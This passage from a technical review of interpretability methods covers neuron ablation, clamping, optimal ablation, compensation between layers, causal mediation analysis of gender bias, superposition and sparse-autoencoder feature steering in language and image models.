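The intervention also uses the correct answer, so it could not correct a model's grammar in ordinary use. It is useful as evidence that the model uses the information that the classifiers detect. The effect lasted into later parts of the sentence, where classifiers could read the grammatical number more accurately even from the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. Belinkov and Glass objected that the study did not report the effect on the model's overall quality. Giulianelli and colleagues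 did report that they compared perplexity on a small set of sentences and found no strong differences, but they gave figures for only one example.

A small change to the whole hidden state can use number information wherever it is stored, including in the short-range units, but it doesn't show which neurons matter. Ablating a single unit shows whether that unit matters, but it can miss number information stored in other units.

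### Ranking neurons with a classifier

A classifier's weights can also serve to rank individual neurons. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did this for LSTM translators and language models. They trained a classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, by minimizing

−Σ log P + λ₁·Σ|w| + λ₂·Σw²

The first penalty pushes weights to zero, as in the sentiment experiment. The second favors spreading weight across similar neurons over putting it all on one. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 2. The first penalty is 2 whether the classifier uses one neuron or both equally. The second is 4 with one neuron but only 1 + 1 = 2 with both, so both neurons appear in the ranking.

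For each part of speech, the researchers ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. They combined these rankings by taking the top neurons that together made up a small share of the total weight for each part of speech, then gradually raising that share.

To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10 percent of neurons and set the rest to zero in the classifier's input. They also retrained the classifier on the neurons they had kept. Semantic tags here are categories such as location or month. The table gives the percentage of English words that the classifier labeled correctly:

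| Network and property | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Language model, parts of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Translator, semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Language model, semantic tags | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |

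The top neurons were much more useful than the bottom ones, but retraining recovered a good deal even from the bottom neurons, so information about these properties is widespread. After retraining, the gap between top and bottom averaged 12.8 points in the translators and 25.5 in the language models, across four tests in English, French and German. Dalvi and colleagues think the translators may spread information more widely, or the difference may come from their reading sentences in both directions. But without retraining, the gap for both English properties was larger in the translators, so the evidence is mixed.

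A baseline that assigns each word its most frequent part of speech is right 91.6 percent of the time, only about two points below the classifier that uses all the translator's neurons. Much of the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from the identity of the word rather than its grammatical role in the sentence.

Some properties were far more localized than others. The researchers counted the neurons that made up the first quarter of a label's total weight. There were only a couple for months, fewer than ten for words such as "when" and "where", and several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Categories with few members were generally the most localized, perhaps partly because the classifier had few words to recognize. One neuron in the English-French translator responded most strongly to the names of months, though "presidential" was also among its top ten words.

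The researchers put the rankings to a harder test by ablating neurons in the running networks. In the translation models, removing neurons in order of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking harmed translation, but less than removing neurons that separately trained models shared. A neuron that helps a classifier recognize nouns is therefore not necessarily one the translation model depends on. In the language models, the researchers tested only the cross-model ranking, and removing its top neurons did much more harm than removing its bottom ones.

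### Agreement in Transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for agreement neurons in Transformers. They did not set neurons to zero. They ran the model on a sentence with the opposite number, such as "The boys near the cars", and copied one neuron's value from there into "The boy near the cars". Let y be the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one. The neuron's effect is then

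y after the change / y before the change − 1

If y rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the effect is 0.2. As in the sentiment swap, the model itself produces the copied value.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects grew towards the top of the network when the verb directly followed its subject. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. This split resembles the LSTM's separate short- and long-range units, although a single adverb made no such difference in the LSTM. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, showed a similar pattern for both kinds of sentence.

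In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons had smaller effects, and the peaks spread over more layers. Agreement therefore seems to depend less on a few neurons as models grow. But the researchers changed only one neuron at a time, so they could not measure the combined effect of a group.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied groups of units in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. They used 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For each contrast, they used half the pairs to select the 1 percent of units (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose activation sizes differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half.

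Switching off the 1 percent of units selected for each contrast lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Gemma lost 20.91 points, Mistral 12.72 and DeepSeek only 0.76. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 contrasts, so the researchers found no general grammar neurons.

Contrasts from different agreement categories, such as subject with verb and determiner with noun ("these cars"), shared 15 to 23 percent of their selected units, while agreement contrasts shared 6 to 8 percent with other contrasts. But the agreement units also overlapped by 13 percent with units that responded when the researchers swapped one noun or verb for another and left the grammar intact, so some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general. In Gemma, English agreement contrasts shared about 10 percent of their units with Russian ones and about 2 percent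 with Chinese ones.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, criticize this work for not verifying that the units affect the model's behavior. The criticism is too broad, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues did ablate the units for each contrast. But they did not ablate the shared agreement units to see whether several kinds of agreement failed together, and they acknowledge that this part of their evidence is mainly correlational.

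Kumon and Yanaka changed whole attention heads, which are larger components than neurons and move information between words. They copied the heads' outputs from one sentence to another. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, the same few heads in the middle layers linked words such as "who" to the place where their noun is missing, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", across seven different constructions. For words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negation, a question or a similar context, the important components varied between constructions. Strengthening the components they had identified made the models better at preferring grammatical sentences.

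## What an ablation or a clamp does and does not prove

The six cases use the same basic experiment, but they differ in details that affect what the results can prove:

| Network | How the researchers chose the neurons | Value imposed | Outcome measured | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Tested every dimension in turn | 0 | Change in −log P of the right label | The other dimensions; networks retrained without the top two |
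| Review-writing LSTM | Took the neuron that best predicted sentiment | +1 or −1 | Ten sample reviews | None in 2017; the unclamped model in 2019 |
| Image classifiers | Tested units in turn, in random order or by their effect on a class | 0 | Loss; overall and per-class accuracy | Random units or directions; networks trained on shuffled labels |
| Image generators | Matched units with objects, then searched for the largest effect | 0, or the unit's average where the object is present | Share of object pixels; image quality | Random units, for the repair of faulty images |
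| Translation LSTMs | Compared separately trained models (erasure) or predicted tense, number and gender (steering) | 0 for erasure; a fixed value for steering | BLEU; share of words that changed as intended | Bottom-ranked neurons for erasure; none for steering |
| Grammar LSTM | Tested every unit in turn | 0 | Accuracy on verb agreement | The other units; random groups when removing several |

### The choice of replacement value

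Every case except the sentiment neuron includes an ablation to zero. But the later layers still receive that zero as the neuron's activation, and it may carry information.

Suppose that each of two neurons controls a yes-or-no output of its own. Neuron A has an activation of 0 on 90 percent of inputs and 10 on the rest, and its output is yes when the activation exceeds 0.5. Neuron B has an activation of 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and its output is yes when the activation exceeds 3, which is always. This is how often each replacement changes the output:

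| Replacement | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 100% |
| The neuron's average (1 for A, 5 for B) | 90% | 0% |
| Its value on another input, chosen at random | 18% | 0% |

Neuron B takes one of two values, and the output never depends on which. Ablating B to zero still makes it look indispensable, because the network never normally receives a zero there. Neuron A is usually zero and never takes its average value, so replacing it with the average would give the network a value it never normally receives.

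Something similar may explain why setting channels to their averages did more harm than setting them to zero in the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, even though they computed a separate average for every position in the grid. Because of the ReLU, many channels may have been at zero on most images. Setting such a channel to its average would then give the later layers a weak signal of its feature in every image. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

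Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the component's information.

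Spoofing may have contributed to the results for the grammar LSTM. Unit 988 should be near zero after a plural subject, so setting it to zero after a singular subject also gives the rest of the network the value it would normally receive after a plural one. Setting the unit somewhere between zero and its usual negative value after a singular subject might have done less harm.

One remedy is resampling, which replaces the activation with the same component's activation on a randomly chosen input. The component does take this value on that input, but the value may conflict with everything else the network has computed about the current input. Resampling changes neuron A's output more often than setting it to zero does, because it sometimes replaces a 0 with a 10.

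Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. The best constant is the value of a that gives the lowest average L. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. Resampling, for example, uses many different constants, and their average harm cannot be lower than that of the best one. Since the best constant also carries no information about the input, any additional harm from another such method must come from spoofing.

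The researchers compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks, both larger than single neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. Mean ablation was usually less harmful than zero ablation here, but the reverse was true on CIFAR-10, so neither is safer for every network.

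The replacement value also affects how much of a model a task seems to need. Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the connections between GPT-2's components and ablated the rest, choosing the connections separately for each method. The remaining loss was 62 percent lower with optimal ablation than with averages, and 88 percent lower than with resampling.

Optimal ablation has its own limits. The best constant depends on the set of inputs, and the search for it can end at a value the component never takes. Li and Janson also acknowledge that it may not eliminate spoofing, because every possible value might convey some information to the model.

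Another option is to take the replacement value from a run on a closely matched input, such as the sentence about Mary and John with other names. Finlayson and colleagues did something similar with singular and plural subjects. The replacement value then fits the rest of the sentence, but researchers have to design suitable pairs for each task. The value also carries some information about the original sentence, so the ablation is only partial.

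### Redundancy and compensation

A harmless ablation does not show that a neuron is unused. Take a network with the output

y = max(h1, h2)

where h1 and h2 are always equal. If both are 3, the output is 3. Ablating h1 leaves max(0, 3) = 3, and ablating h2 leaves 3 as well. Ablating both gives 0. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the output completely.

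Here the second neuron was already doing the same job. In language models, components can also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers looked at the logit of the model's most probable next token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its values with values from 15 other prompts.

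They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the later layers recompute their outputs after the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation should also disrupt the later layers.

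Later layers made up for the loss in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the logit. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that normally adds 2 to the logit would lower the final logit by only 0.6, so the experiment would understate the layer's contribution. The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in how the later layers responded.

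Dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing neurons, can't explain the backups in this model because the model was trained without it. The researchers conjecture that training may occasionally damage components even without dropout, which would favor networks that have backups.

In the feed-forward blocks, an ablation can also have no effect because a later neuron was already cancelling the ablated one. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the output and a later neuron subtracts whatever the first one added. The output is 0. Ablating the first neuron leaves nothing to subtract, so the output is still 0, even though no backup has taken over.

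Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such cancellation in unablated models. They recorded what each layer adds to the hidden state over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighboring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

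The next layer may also undo part of what an experimenter adds when clamping or steering. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme values. Cancelling a fifth of the change would not explain it, since a change only 25 percent larger would make up for the loss. But the next layer completely cancelled some of the directions they examined and reinforced a smaller set, so the strength that steering requires could depend heavily on the direction. The researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. An earlier study had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, so a model can evidently compensate for ablations without this kind of routine correction.

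Both studies changed whole layers, so they do not show how strongly a network compensates for the loss of one neuron. They do weaken the argument that a component is unimportant because ablating it has a small total effect. *The Hydra Effect* raises this concern about earlier ablation work, including that of Morcos and colleagues, and adds that more important components may well be better protected. Researchers can respond by ablating groups, as Meyes and colleagues did with pairs, or by measuring direct effects. A large total effect is easier to interpret, unless spoofing caused it.

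### Neurons that encode a property without being used

Before intervening, researchers often use a probe to choose the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this can go wrong even when the goal is only to find where information is. A strong probe can predict a property accurately from poorly chosen neurons, so the usual check, which measures a probe's accuracy on the top-ranked neurons, can make a poor ranking look good. In some of their 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, one type of probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those it had ranked lowest, than another type was with the neurons it had ranked highest. The stronger probe's advantage came partly from memorization, as it was also better at learning arbitrary labels for words.

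In multilingual BERT, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the number of wrong words in most combinations. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words or punctuation rather than the same word in another form. The order of ablation made little difference, so neurons that encoded an attribute were no more necessary than the others.

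This test was easy, however, because the researchers did not hide any words and BERT only had to copy a word from its input. Several hundred neurons may be unnecessary for copying "makes" but still matter for predicting it from the rest of the sentence.

Shifting the neurons had much more effect. To turn one value of an attribute into another, such as masculine into feminine, Antverg and Belinkov changed each selected activation h to

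h + α(q′ − q)

where q is the neuron's average for the original value and q′ its average for the desired one. The strength α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success when the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" for "makes". For gender in Spanish, they used the 50 neurons in layer 2 whose averages differed most:

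| Change to the 50 neurons | Intended change | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0% | 1% |
| Shifted | 37% | 49% |

Changing these neurons clearly affects the model's output, although the model still works without them. But a strength of 8 is extreme. If a neuron averages −0.2 for masculine words and 0.3 for feminine ones, the shift adds 4, eight times the difference between the averages, which may be far outside the neuron's normal range. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons can change the word, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them to represent gender in ordinary text.

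The design also favors the simple ranking by difference in average activation, because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that same difference. The ranking's top neurons therefore move furthest, and its bottom neurons hardly move. This ranking beat the probe-based rankings in these tests, but a fairer comparison would shift every set of neurons by the same amount, as the September 2026 study of language neurons did when it shifted random neurons by equal numbers of standard deviations.

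The translation experiments by Dalvi and colleagues support the distinction between encoding and use without this problem, because the researchers set neurons to zero for every ranking they used.

### Necessity, sufficiency and side effects

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary to an output, given the rest of the network as it is. Clamping tests whether changing the neuron is sufficient to produce an output. The answers can be opposite, as two simple rules show:

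| Rule | Ablate h1 when both neurons are 3 | Clamp h1 at 5 when both neurons are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| y = max(h1, h2) | y stays at 3 | y rises from 0 to 5 |
| y = h1 · h2 | y falls from 9 to 0 | y stays at 0 |

Under the first rule, either neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary, while under the second, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Sufficiency can also depend on the input: activating the door units in the church generator produced a door on a wall but not in the sky. A neuron that is necessary to a trained network may not be necessary for the task, as the retrained GloVe networks showed.

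A successful intervention can also do more than the experimenter intended. In the Spanish gender test, 49 percent of the words were wrong but only 37 percent had changed as intended. The other 12 points, about a quarter of the errors, were something else. Counting only the intended changes would miss these errors, while counting all errors together would overstate the neurons' control over gender. A claim that a neuron controls one property therefore needs measurements of other properties too.

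### Direct and indirect effects

Ablation shows how the output changes without a neuron, but not how much of an input's influence normally passes through it. Researchers outside machine learning developed causal mediation analysis for questions of this kind. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treat a neuron as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

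They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Two further runs divide it for a given neuron:

- For the direct effect, the model reads "man", but the researchers hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".
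- For the indirect effect, the model reads "nurse", but the researchers set the neuron to its value for "man".

This small example measures effects as differences instead of ratios. Let x be 0 for "nurse" and 1 for "man", let the neuron be z = 2x, and let the output be y = 3z + 4x. Changing the word from "nurse" to "man" raises y from 0 to 10. Changing the word while holding z at 0 raises y by 4, the direct effect. Setting z to 2 while leaving x at 0 raises y by 6, the indirect effect. The two add up to the total because the network is linear. If the output also contained the product z·x, the total would be 12, but the direct and indirect effects would still be 4 and 6, because the remaining 2 appears only when the word and the neuron change together.

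*The Hydra Effect* uses the same terms but divides the effect differently. In that paper, the cause is an ablated layer, and the direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through later layers. In the gender study, the cause is a word, and the direct effect is the part that does not pass through the neuron under study.

Vig and colleagues used 2,873 prompts, combining 169 professions with 17 sentence beginnings. In GPT-2 small, the total effect averaged 112.3, but the indirect effects of the individual neurons summed to only 4.0. Changing 4 percent of the neurons at once matched the total effect. The researchers had chosen these neurons by their individual effects, so testing neurons one at a time identified a powerful group but greatly underestimated its combined effect. A copy of the model with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12, so the bias came from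 training.

Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as synergistic. Part of the gap between the neurons' combined effect and the sum of their individual effects may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5, each has an effect of 0.5, and the sum is 5. Together they multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, an effect of about 57, even though no neuron has made any other more effective. The researchers report, however, that their results hold with other measures, such as differences in probability.

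Mediation analysis avoids arbitrary replacement values by setting the neuron to a value that the model computed for a related sentence. The combination can still be unusual, since the neuron responds to "man" while the parts of the model that do not depend on it respond to "nurse". The result also applies only to the input change the researchers chose, so a neuron that carries none of the difference between "nurse" and "man" may still be essential to predicting a pronoun at all.

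### Stating claims that can fail

In the same year as their experiments on selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that research on single neurons relied too much on intuition. A neuron with a recognizable meaning is easy to think about, which encourages people to assume that it explains part of the network's behavior. They asked researchers to state in advance which results would prove them wrong, and showed how to strengthen a claim about feature-selective neurons in four steps:

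| Strength | Claim | Main weakness or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Their existence does not show that they do anything |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Predicts the result of an intervention |
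| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity | Predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be |

The strong version also includes a competing explanation, that the network relies more on features spread across neurons. If so, removing a direction that represents curves should do more harm than removing single curve neurons. Leavitt and Morcos praise *GAN Dissection* for changing a set of units to test whether they control an object, rather than only showing that the units and the object tend to appear together.

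The prediction about images with the feature would have been useful in the dispute over image classifiers, where damage to single classes hardly affected average accuracy. Even the strong version needs the controls discussed above. If two neurons duplicate each other, ablating either one may do no harm, so the predicted proportion will not hold even though the network uses both. The comparison with a direction also needs a control for the size of the change.

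Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment on the sentiment neuron altered only a separate classifier, not the language model. Leavitt and Morcos describe the result too broadly when they cite it as finding that ablating the neuron hardly affects the network's ability to detect sentiment.

A strong claim about the model itself might be that giving the sentiment neuron the value it takes in a review of the opposite sentiment will reverse the tone of the next sentence. This should work more often than equally large changes to other neurons, without changing the product under review or the fluency of the text. If changing other neurons worked just as well, the effect would not be specific to the sentiment neuron. If the replacement had no effect, the next step would be to replace the values of other sentiment-related neurons at the same time, because they might be compensating. The 2019 experiment on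 fake reviews tested part of this claim by comparing success rates and fluency with and without the clamp.

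## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to change

The controls described so far help an experimenter find out what one neuron does, but they are of little use if no single neuron represents the concept being studied. A network can represent a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across several neurons in fixed proportions. Overwriting one of those neurons changes only part of that concept's representation, and also affects other concepts that share the neuron.

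Suppose a layer has two neurons, and concepts A and B lie along the directions

A: (1, 1)/√2  and  B: (1, −1)/√2

The amount of each concept is the dot product of the layer's activations with its direction. If A is 1 and B is 0, both neurons have an activation of 0.71. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 0.71), which amounts to A = 0.5 and B = −0.5. The ablation has removed only half of A and has introduced a negative amount of B, which the input did not contain. The effect also depends on what else is present:

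| Intervention | Starting from A = 1, B = 0 | Starting from A = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the first neuron | A = 0.5, B = −0.5 | A = 0, B = 0 |
| Zero the second neuron | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | A = 1, B = 1 |
| Remove the direction of A | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 |

When both concepts are present, the activations are (1.41, 0). Ablating the second neuron changes nothing because its activation is already 0, even though both concepts depend on it as much as on the first. Only removing A's direction deletes A and leaves B unchanged in both cases.

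### Why a concept might line up with a neuron

If a layer were purely linear, one could rotate its axes, so that each new neuron was a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation without changing the outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing distinguishes the axes of single neurons from any other directions.

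ReLU gives the neuron axes a special status because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, it turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Expressed as amounts of A and B, the same sums are (0, 1.41). ReLU leaves these amounts unchanged, and converting them back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only linear changes before a ReLU that a linear change after it can undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

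They checked this on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs. Just before a ReLU, they applied either a random reordering and rescaling of the channels or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than the reordering and rescaling did.

The gates of an LSTM also act on each cell separately, which is why Radford and colleagues suspected that the gates had produced the sentiment neuron. Word embeddings have no operation that acts on each dimension separately. Elhage and colleagues say that the hidden state passed between Transformer layers has none either, and that it makes no sense to analyze single dimensions of a word embedding.

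The erasure results complicate this view, since a single GloVe dimension dominated almost every task and two of BERT's 768 dimensions did exceptional damage when erased. BERT's normalization step multiplies each dimension by its own factor, so the axes aren't quite interchangeable. GloVe has no such step, so something in its training may have made particular dimensions more important.

### Rotating the axes

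Giving the axes a special status encourages concepts to line up with neurons, but whether they do has to be tested. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, examined the upper layers of several networks and found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. They concluded that the meaning was in the layer as a whole.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this claim with a larger set of concepts. They took AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene and matched the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with concepts by overlap. The method was similar to that of the later ski-resort study, but they used images in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and colors. They then counted how many different concepts had a detector, meaning a unit that matched the concept.

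They then applied a random rotation to the layer, which turned each of the 256 axes into a mixture of all the units, and again counted the concepts that had a detector. The number fell by 80 percent. With smaller rotations it fell less, and it kept falling as the rotation grew. But if the next layer undid the rotation, the network would classify every image as before, so a layer can be equally useful for the task with far fewer recognizable units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, also reports a significant drop after rotation in both networks tested.

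The neurons thus matched human concepts much better than random mixtures did, but a carefully chosen combination of three or four neurons might match a concept better than any one of them. A random rotation would almost never produce that combination, so the comparison doesn't rule it out.

Godfrey and colleagues later repeated the test to see whether ReLU was responsible. In an ordinary 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. They also trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and there rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer network that also lacks an activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. But both networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet, whichever axes the researchers used. These results are good evidence that concepts line up with neurons because of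 the activation function.

A unit can match a concept without affecting the output, so Zhou and colleagues combined the rotation with ablation in their 2018 reply to Morcos and colleagues. They rotated a late layer of AlexNet or ResNet18, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the layer back. Ablating real units harmed the worst-affected class more than ablating these random directions. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny.

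The comparison does not control for the size of the change. A rotation preserves a layer's total squared activation but tends to spread it more evenly, so ablating one of the most active units may remove more activation than ablating any random direction. This could explain some of those units' extra importance.

Training also affects how strongly information about a class is concentrated in single units. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, no single unit in that layer mattered much to any class, and far fewer units matched a concept. Overall accuracy was only 2 percent lower. The preceding layer became more specialized, apparently compensating for the change.

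If training reliably assigned concepts to neurons, separately trained networks would have the same neurons in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one small network to the late layers of another through a connecting layer. The combined network was almost as accurate as the originals when the connecting layer could mix channels freely, and accuracy fell by less than 10 points at all but one of the positions tested when it could only reorder and rescale them. Most of what the two networks share therefore seems to lie along single channels, but some of it is available only by mixing channels.

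### More concepts than neurons

Other evidence suggested that a single neuron may not be the right thing to change. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes images optimized to activate single neurons in the later layers of an image classifier. Some were hybrids, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, and the same hybrid often appeared regardless of where the optimization started. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

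In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, offered an explanation they call superposition. A network may be able to use far more features, meaning recognizable properties of the input, than it has neurons. It can store them all by giving each its own direction, with some confusion between them as a result.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It used a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

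A simplified pentagon, with five directions of length 1, shows why this works only for rare features. The table gives the dot product of the layer's activations with each direction:

| Direction | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

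With one feature present, ReLU removes the negative values, and a threshold above 0.31 removes the rest of the confusion. With two present, the strongest signal is for feature 2, which is absent. This confusion does less harm when features are rarer, because they occur together less often. If the features occur independently, two or more are present in 26 percent of inputs when each is absent 80 percent of the time, but in only 8 percent when each is absent 90 percent of the time.

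At most one of the pentagon's five directions can lie along an axis, so at least four of the features involve both neurons. This problem is more serious than the one with concepts A and B, which also made both neurons polysemantic. New axes would have separated A and B, but no choice of axes can separate five features in two dimensions.

Removing a direction also has side effects here. If only feature 3 is present, deleting the direction of feature 1 reduces feature 3 to 1 − 0.81², or about 35 percent, of its strength. This effect is much smaller in larger layers, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Deleting a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to another feature's direction would weaken that feature by only 1 percent.

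Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. They acknowledge that some neurons correspond to clean features, more often in image classifiers than in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesis, but adds that many features researchers have found as directions are substantially more monosemantic than neurons, meaning they come closer to representing one thing.

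### Clamping a feature

Researchers who accept this account change directions. If they know which concept they want, they can compute a steering vector from examples, as with the sentiment directions in GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any concepts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state x from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

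z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)  and  x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned weights, and σ is an activation function that sets small values to zero. In a common version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z)

The second term pushes the autoencoder to encode each hidden state with as few nonzero entries of z as possible. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. Someone then has to find out what each feature represents, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it.

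In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models, and found millions of features. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that it was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and that features of this kind also responded to pictures. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as a specific combination of neurons. When the researchers turned it up, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.

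They clamped the feature much as Radford and colleagues had clamped the sentiment neuron. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps:

1. Compute the features z and the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
2. Set the chosen feature to a fixed value α and leave the others alone.
3. Rebuild the hidden state from the altered features.
4. Add e back, so that whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place, and run the rest of the model.

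Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, everything else cancels, and the new hidden state is

x + (α − z_f)·w_f

where z_f is the feature's original activation and w_f is its direction. If z_f is 2 and α is 10, the procedure adds 8 times the direction. If z_f is 0, it adds 10 times the direction. Unlike the clamp on the sentiment neuron, it changes many numbers in the hidden state at once, in fixed proportions.

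The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature may be less specific than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the work but objects that people name features after the texts that activate them most. According to this critique, most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations may therefore mean something else, and clamping the feature at a high value shows only what strong activations do.

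### How features compare with simpler methods

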